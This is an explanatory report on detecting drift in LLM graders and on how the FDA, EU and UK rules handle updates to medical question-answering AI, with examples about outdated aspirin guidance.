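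Newer models are not reliably better graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) had successive MiniMax releases mark the same sets of answers and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between one release and the next. The latest release reversed its preference in 14.7% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested graders of search results, a newer Gemini model misjudged 5.7% of the items that its predecessor had judged correctly, and a newer Qwen model misjudged 22.6%. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared older and newer versions of an essay grader five times and could not show that any update left the scores equivalent. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

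*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether the system or its grader has changed. Before monitoring starts, people rate a fixed set of answers, called anchors. While the system is in use, the current grader re-marks one anchor for every five new answers. The anchors' text never changes, so if the gap between the grader's marks and the human ratings shifts, the grader must have changed. When the alarm for the system goes off first, the method waits for up to 300 more answers to see whether the anchor alarm follows before attributing the change to the system.

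Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and text summaries, replacing one Gemini grader with a newer, slightly more lenient one. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on the chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to the system. A stricter grader is a better test of the method, because its lower marks can be mistaken for a worse system. When Li made the grader stricter by rewriting its instructions, the method identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers.

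The number of anchors matters a great deal. With only 50, re-marked once for every 20 new answers, the method detected the lenient grader in four of 60 runs. When Li simulated a much stricter grader, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

Many teams repeat an ordinary significance test each time a new mark arrives. On the chatbot answers, Li found that this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does. Li's method uses a test that remains valid however often the team checks the results.

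A hospital whose safety score has dropped can first check whether the grader's marks on the anchors have moved. If they have, it repairs or replaces the grader and re-marks the stored answers. If they haven't, it runs the regression set on the live system. A worse result points to a change in the system, while an unchanged result suggests that people are asking different questions. Li's data were not medical, and a medical anchor set must be updated as clinical guidance changes. For example, an answer that clinicians rated correct under the 2016 aspirin statement would now deserve a different rating. Fixed anchors also can't show how well the grader marks new kinds of question, so Abou Mrad and colleagues pair them with clinicians' review of recent answers.

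### When to restrict or withdraw a system

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it act and who can give the order, including at night. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a warning threshold that starts an investigation and a stop threshold that suspends the tool when safety is at risk. The table gives invented example thresholds for a medical question-answering system.

| Event | Action |
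|---|---|
| New advice on a topic is out, and the system still gives the old advice | Block or label that topic until the update passes its tests |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Treat it as an untested version: run the regression set that day, and have a clinician check high-severity answers until it passes |
| Clinicians confirm a severe error on one topic | Stop answering on that topic, and search the stored answers for similar errors |
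| Severe errors exceed the limit across several topics, or nobody can find the cause | Return to the previous version |
| The previous version is unavailable or has the same fault | Withdraw the system |

When a fault is confined to one topic, restricting the system is usually better than withdrawing it, because withdrawal also deprives doctors of its good answers. The case for withdrawal is stronger when nobody knows how far the fault extends. Automated scores should not delay the decision. Abou Mrad and colleagues would reverse a release whenever clinical performance falls short, even if the grader's scores have improved.

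Disabling a grader because it has drifted can itself cause harm if the grader blocks unsafe answers before doctors see them. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore advise checking the fallback before release. For a whole system, this means checking that when it is switched off, doctors can still reach the guidelines and the on-call pharmacist, and the screen shows that the system is off.

The cause should be found before the model is retrained, because more training would not fix a faulty library or a drifting grader and could damage other answers. The repaired version then goes through the whole procedure again, with the failure that prompted the withdrawal added to the regression set.

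## What regulators ask when a model changes

Hospitals and developers mostly decide for themselves how to check an updated model. A regulator looks at the change only if the law treats the system as a medical device, and many medical question-answering systems fall outside that definition.

### Which systems count as devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Using a language model doesn't by itself make a product a device. The FDA noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for its advisers, that companies generally don't intend foundation models as devices, though a product built on one may qualify.

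US law also exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's details or a guideline, and support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Professionals must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

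The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces and directs it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

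A tool that tells a doctor what the USPSTF recommends on aspirin, and links to the statement, could plausibly qualify for the exemption. Its maker normally decides this without asking the FDA. The FDA then reviews neither the first version nor any update, and the maker doesn't have to show the FDA that the tool now gives the 2022 advice instead of the 2016 advice.

The exemption depends on doctors being able to catch a bad recommendation by reading its basis, which is a weak safeguard against outdated advice. If an answer cites the 2016 statement, a doctor who doesn't know about the 2022 statement will find that the citation supports the answer.

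The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, so a chatbot sold to help people decide about aspirin could be a device. General chatbots reach far more patients, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that they don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

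The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by then, but no generative AI device, according to a government spokesperson. The consultancy Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA cleared UpDoc, which has a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise, in December 2025. The two accounts may be compatible, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, and the FDA's 2024 paper counts a device as generative only if the generative model is integral to its output. On either account, the FDA has not authorised an open-ended medical question-answering system, so there is no precedent for how it would treat an update to one.

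### A plan for changes agreed in advance

A device maker must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe certain changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying each time. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

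FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for changes to an AI device should contain. The agency issued a new version in August 2025. The recommendations apply to all three main routes to market: showing that a device is equivalent to an existing one, applying for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, and seeking the full approval that the riskiest devices need. They are not binding, and makers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

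A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

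The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the maker to test, and all within the device's existing intended use. A change described as "improve the model as medical knowledge develops" would therefore be too vague, and offering patients a system intended for cardiologists would fall outside its intended use. If a new version fails the tests in the protocol, the maker can't release it under the plan.

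Few devices have a plan, according to a study in *JAMA Health Forum*. The guidance may also fit language models poorly. Its six worked examples include software for monitoring patients, assessing skin lesions and adjusting ventilators, but no question-answering system.

### A yearly guideline refresh

Suppose the maker of a question-answering system for doctors wants to update it every January with the past year's guideline changes. A plan might look like this.

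| Part of the plan | Invented content for the refresh |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Replace superseded recommendations from a named list of bodies, on topics the system already covers, in the document library and by fine-tuning |
| Modification protocol | Use only final recommendations, checked by two clinicians; keep the foundation model fixed; test changed advice, unchanged advice and high-severity topics separately; keep the previous version ready |
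| Impact assessment | Weigh more current advice against forgetting, partly incorporated revisions and losses that build up over several refreshes |

The 2022 aspirin statement would have fitted such a plan because it concerned the same drug, patients and decision as the 2016 one. But a maker writing the plan in 2020 could not have described the new advice, only the kind of change to expect, such as a different age limit or a weaker recommendation.

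New recommendations are harder to plan for. Nearly a third of the revisions in ChronoEvo, which tests for partly incorporated changes, added advice where there had been none. Some additions would only add detail to a topic the system already covers. Others would introduce a new treatment or patient group, and the maker would have to judge whether the system was still within its intended use.

The pass mark in the protocol matters more than the list of changes. If the protocol required only that overall accuracy not fall, the maker could release the hypothetical update that broke 12 dosing answers without further FDA review. The plan needs a separate limit for each high-severity topic and a comparison with the version the FDA first authorised.

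A yearly cycle is also slow. If the service gets 20 questions a day about starting aspirin after 60 and a revision appears just after the January release, the system could give 7,300 outdated answers before the next release, or 3,650 if the revision appears mid-year. Under the hospital's 14-day deadline, the number was 280. The maker could solve this by writing a plan that allows library replacements at any time after a short, targeted test, and fine-tuning once a year with the full set of tests.

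Even this plan wouldn't cover a new foundation model from the supplier, because the device maker can't describe in advance a change that another company will design. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the same problem with changes to instructions and retrieval in generative AI devices.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

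On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate these devices. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, and the FDA states on its web page that it proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued key guidance only years later, so formal rules on generative AI could take months or years.

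The paper sketches a way to judge risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, for which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels. The aspirin examples in the table are invented.

| Position | Aspirin example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | "Your ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is 12%" |
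| Gives information that directs action | "At 64, you should not start aspirin" |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Drafts an order to stop aspirin for a doctor to sign |
| Acts on its own | Cancels the prescription |

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice alone can also rank high, as when a system tells someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the device regulation specialist Adrienne Lenz (2026) likens the scheme to ISO 14971's combination of probability and severity, because an error is more likely to cause harm when fewer people can stop it.

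The FDA looks at what the software does and gives little weight to its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a directive answer less directive. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients, or for generalists outside a specialty, carry more risk because those users are less able to spot mistakes. A conversation that starts with general facts about aspirin may end with an instruction, so the FDA would consider how whole conversations could realistically develop.

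Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, or how a position on the two axes would map to the FDA's three existing risk classes. A developer can use the scheme to think about risk, but not to determine which application to file.

### Testing like a doctor's training

The FDA is considering a two-stage method for assessing a device before marketing, based loosely on how doctors qualify. The maker would run large-scale written tests and then confirm the results in clinical or similar conditions. The agency thinks ordinary software testing, which samples the possible inputs and outputs, may be impractical when users can type anything.

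The tests would cover the finished product as people will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Joanne Eglovitch, 2026). This matters for updates because a maker that changes its instructions or document library changes the product's configuration, even when the foundation model stays the same.

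Several of the ten written-test subjects that Innolitics lists are ones a careful hospital would already test, such as repeated and reworded questions, staying within scope, needless refusals, dose calculations and results for different groups of patients. Two bear directly on outdated advice. The clinical knowledge test covers current guidelines, and the calibration test would count false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. A system that confidently tells a 64-year-old that aspirin is a matter of personal choice could fail both.

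A device maker could confirm these results by running the system on past patient records, running it silently in a clinic, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, or carrying out a prospective study. The FDA would not always expect a prospective study. Markers, including any language model used as one, would have to be independent of the device maker and the model's developer.

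Lenz notes that the paper doesn't discuss how a maker should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though pass marks should come from those requirements. A maker could test all ten subjects thoroughly and still choose pass marks that allow 15% of the device's answers on changed recommendations to be outdated.

### Changes made by the maker or its supplier

The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring after release. The maker would periodically repeat the written tests and check the results against limits set in advance, independent clinicians would review a sample of real questions and answers, and the maker would watch for declining performance as patients, data or parts of the system change. The results from before marketing would serve as the baseline. The maker would run the same tests again after a change to the model, instructions, search or safeguards and compare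 the results with that baseline.

Repeating the same tests would reveal whether the system has forgotten anything they cover, as a regression set does. The tests can't show whether it has learned a recommendation published after they were written, so the maker would also have to add questions, which would have no baseline score.

Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls for model changes, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release. The FDA also asks how makers should detect and assess a supplier's changes to the underlying foundation model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers, but both depend on the supplier agreeing to notify customers or keep old versions available.

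Device makers often know little about the model they build on. The FDA therefore proposes letting suppliers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency in a "foundation model device master file." A file might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health tests, and the supplier's commitments about updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. The FDA already uses a similar arrangement for drugs. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that a company that makes gel capsules can disclose its recipe to the agency without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsules.

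A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe. The file would do little for hospitals, which couldn't read it. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose this information, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The commitments about updates would help most with forgetting, since a device maker that knows when the model will change can test for lost knowledge before its customers notice it.

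### Less certainty before marketing, more checking afterwards

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before marketing if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers and would gain from a lighter process, strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The argument is sound for guidelines that don't exist yet, because no test can include them.

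The case for relying on monitoring after release is weaker for errors that a test could have found. If clinicians review a random 1 in 20 of a system's live answers, an average of 20 severe errors will have reached users by the time the reviewers see the first one. This holds at any error rate, because a lower rate only makes the 20 errors take longer to accumulate. A written test could find the same fault before release without harming anyone. Regulators could reasonably accept monitoring in place of evidence that can't be gathered before marketing, but not in place of a few thousand test cases on known dangers, such as telling a heart-attack survivor to stop aspirin.

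Lenz adds that the FDA has made a similar offer before. Its general benefit-risk guidance already allows postmarket data to answer remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data for this purpose. Lenz also thinks some of the proposed postmarket controls may require new legal powers.

A digital health pilot called TEMPO already exempts participating companies from the usual authorisation before marketing while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

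### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, care providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to plan tests and manage risk, but opposes using them to decide a device's legal class. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around the categories instead of the risks.

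The Chamber objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that a tool that collects information for a later appointment differs greatly from one that tells a patient to change a dose today. That distinction is reasonable, but the FDA has grounds for caution because people in the study by Bean and colleagues did much worse with chatbots than the models did alone. If makers want lower requirements for patient tools, the FDA could reasonably ask them for results from tests with patients.

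Clinicians' organisations are more concerned about who is responsible for errors. Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is persuasive for changes to a model's weights, which a hospital can't inspect, but less so for a document library that the hospital maintains itself. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still supports innovation.

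Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that the FDA should oversee AI companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The Chamber's position would not bring those products under review. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is legally a device, and argues that the use of generative AI should not determine the answer.

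The same groups had already disagreed in 2025, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. The device lobby argued that quality-management rules already cover monitoring, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Lenz's analysis exposes a weakness in that argument. The quality rules require a maker to test again when it changes a design, but a generative system can get worse without the maker changing anything.

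### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption like the American one for decision support. Software that informs decisions about an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment is a device, and is nearly always in class IIa or higher, the second-lowest of the four main classes. Its maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. A tool that only searches a library of guidelines usually isn't a device, but one that applies the aspirin advice to a 64-year-old patient probably is.

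In the EU, the term "significant change" matters mainly for older products. A device lawfully sold under the previous rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on its risk class, if its maker meets certain conditions and makes no significant change to its design or intended purpose. EU guidance counts a change to the algorithm as significant, but not a minor bug fix. A maker that adds a language model to an old symptom checker would therefore probably lose the extra time.

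The maker of a product certified under the current regulation must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance. If a modified algorithm changes how the software performs or interprets data, the software must get a new product identifier, which could alert a hospital to the substantive change.

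The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the maker described beforehand do not require one, so the Act allows for something like the American change control plan. A yearly update to reflect new guidelines could qualify as a planned change if the original documents described the method and its limits. An unexpected replacement of the foundation model would be much less likely to qualify.

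These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 Act set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. A month later, the Commission also proposed revising the device rules so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical devices. A maker planning a 2028 release could therefore face quite different obligations depending on which amendments become law.

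The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Suppliers must give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and cannot do, although some freely licensed open models are exempt. Unlike the FDA's proposed master file, this documentation is mandatory and goes directly to the device maker. The requirement doesn't oblige suppliers to keep old versions available.

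### The United Kingdom

The MHRA has said since 2023 that a general language model is probably not a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a version adapted for a medical purpose probably is. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to run a monitoring system for the whole life of a product and report serious incidents within 15 days. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator agreed on principles for change control plans, but the principles are not law.

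England's health service also requires risk assessments from developers (under DCB0129) and adopting organisations (under DCB0160), whether or not the system is a medical device. A guideline tool that did not need FDA review would therefore still need both assessments before an NHS hospital could use it.

Both standards require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. A hazard log supports this argument. It lists each way the system could harm a patient, its causes, the measures that reduce the risk and the risk that remains. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, approves the work.

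An entry for the aspirin service might list the hazard as "a patient starts aspirin on superseded advice". The causes would include a missed guideline update, a passage retrieved from the old version, and a supplier's change that brought back the old answer. The controls might be a named library owner, an archive separate from the live index, and a regression test on every new version. The evidence would be the test results and the dates of recent updates.

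Developers must repeat the process when they modify a system. For the yearly refresh, the developer would revisit every hazard whose evidence came from the old version. The hospital would then check whether the developer's new argument held for its own patients and staff. If a hosted model changes without notice, the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

A safety case depends on its hazard log, but the standards don't list hazards for language models, so an officer who doesn't know that models can forget clinical knowledge may leave that hazard out. Khozam's complaint that the standards assume predictable software also applies here. A hospital can record a low probability for a hazard without knowing how often the model makes that error.

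### Where the rules name outdated or forgotten knowledge

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Outdated knowledge | Forgotten knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, not binding | Implied, through the planned tests | Implied, through the tests and impact assessment |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Questions only | Named, in the tests of current guidelines and false confidence | Implied, through repeating the original tests |
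| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Implied, because devices must reflect the "state of the art" | Implied, through control of changes |
| EU AI Act | Device duties not yet in force | Implied, through required accuracy | Implied, because accuracy must last through the system's life |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory in the NHS in England | Only if the hazard log includes it | Only if the hazard log includes it |

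The clearest request for evidence about outdated advice therefore comes from a non-binding document. Its ten test topics do not include forgetting, so a maker could repeat all the tests after an update and report higher average scores without listing the questions the model no longer answers correctly.

Hospitals can ask for that list themselves. NHS hospitals can record "an update removes correct advice" as a hazard under DCB0160 and refuse the new version until the supplier provides results for both versions on the same cases. Hospitals elsewhere can put the same condition in the purchase contract.
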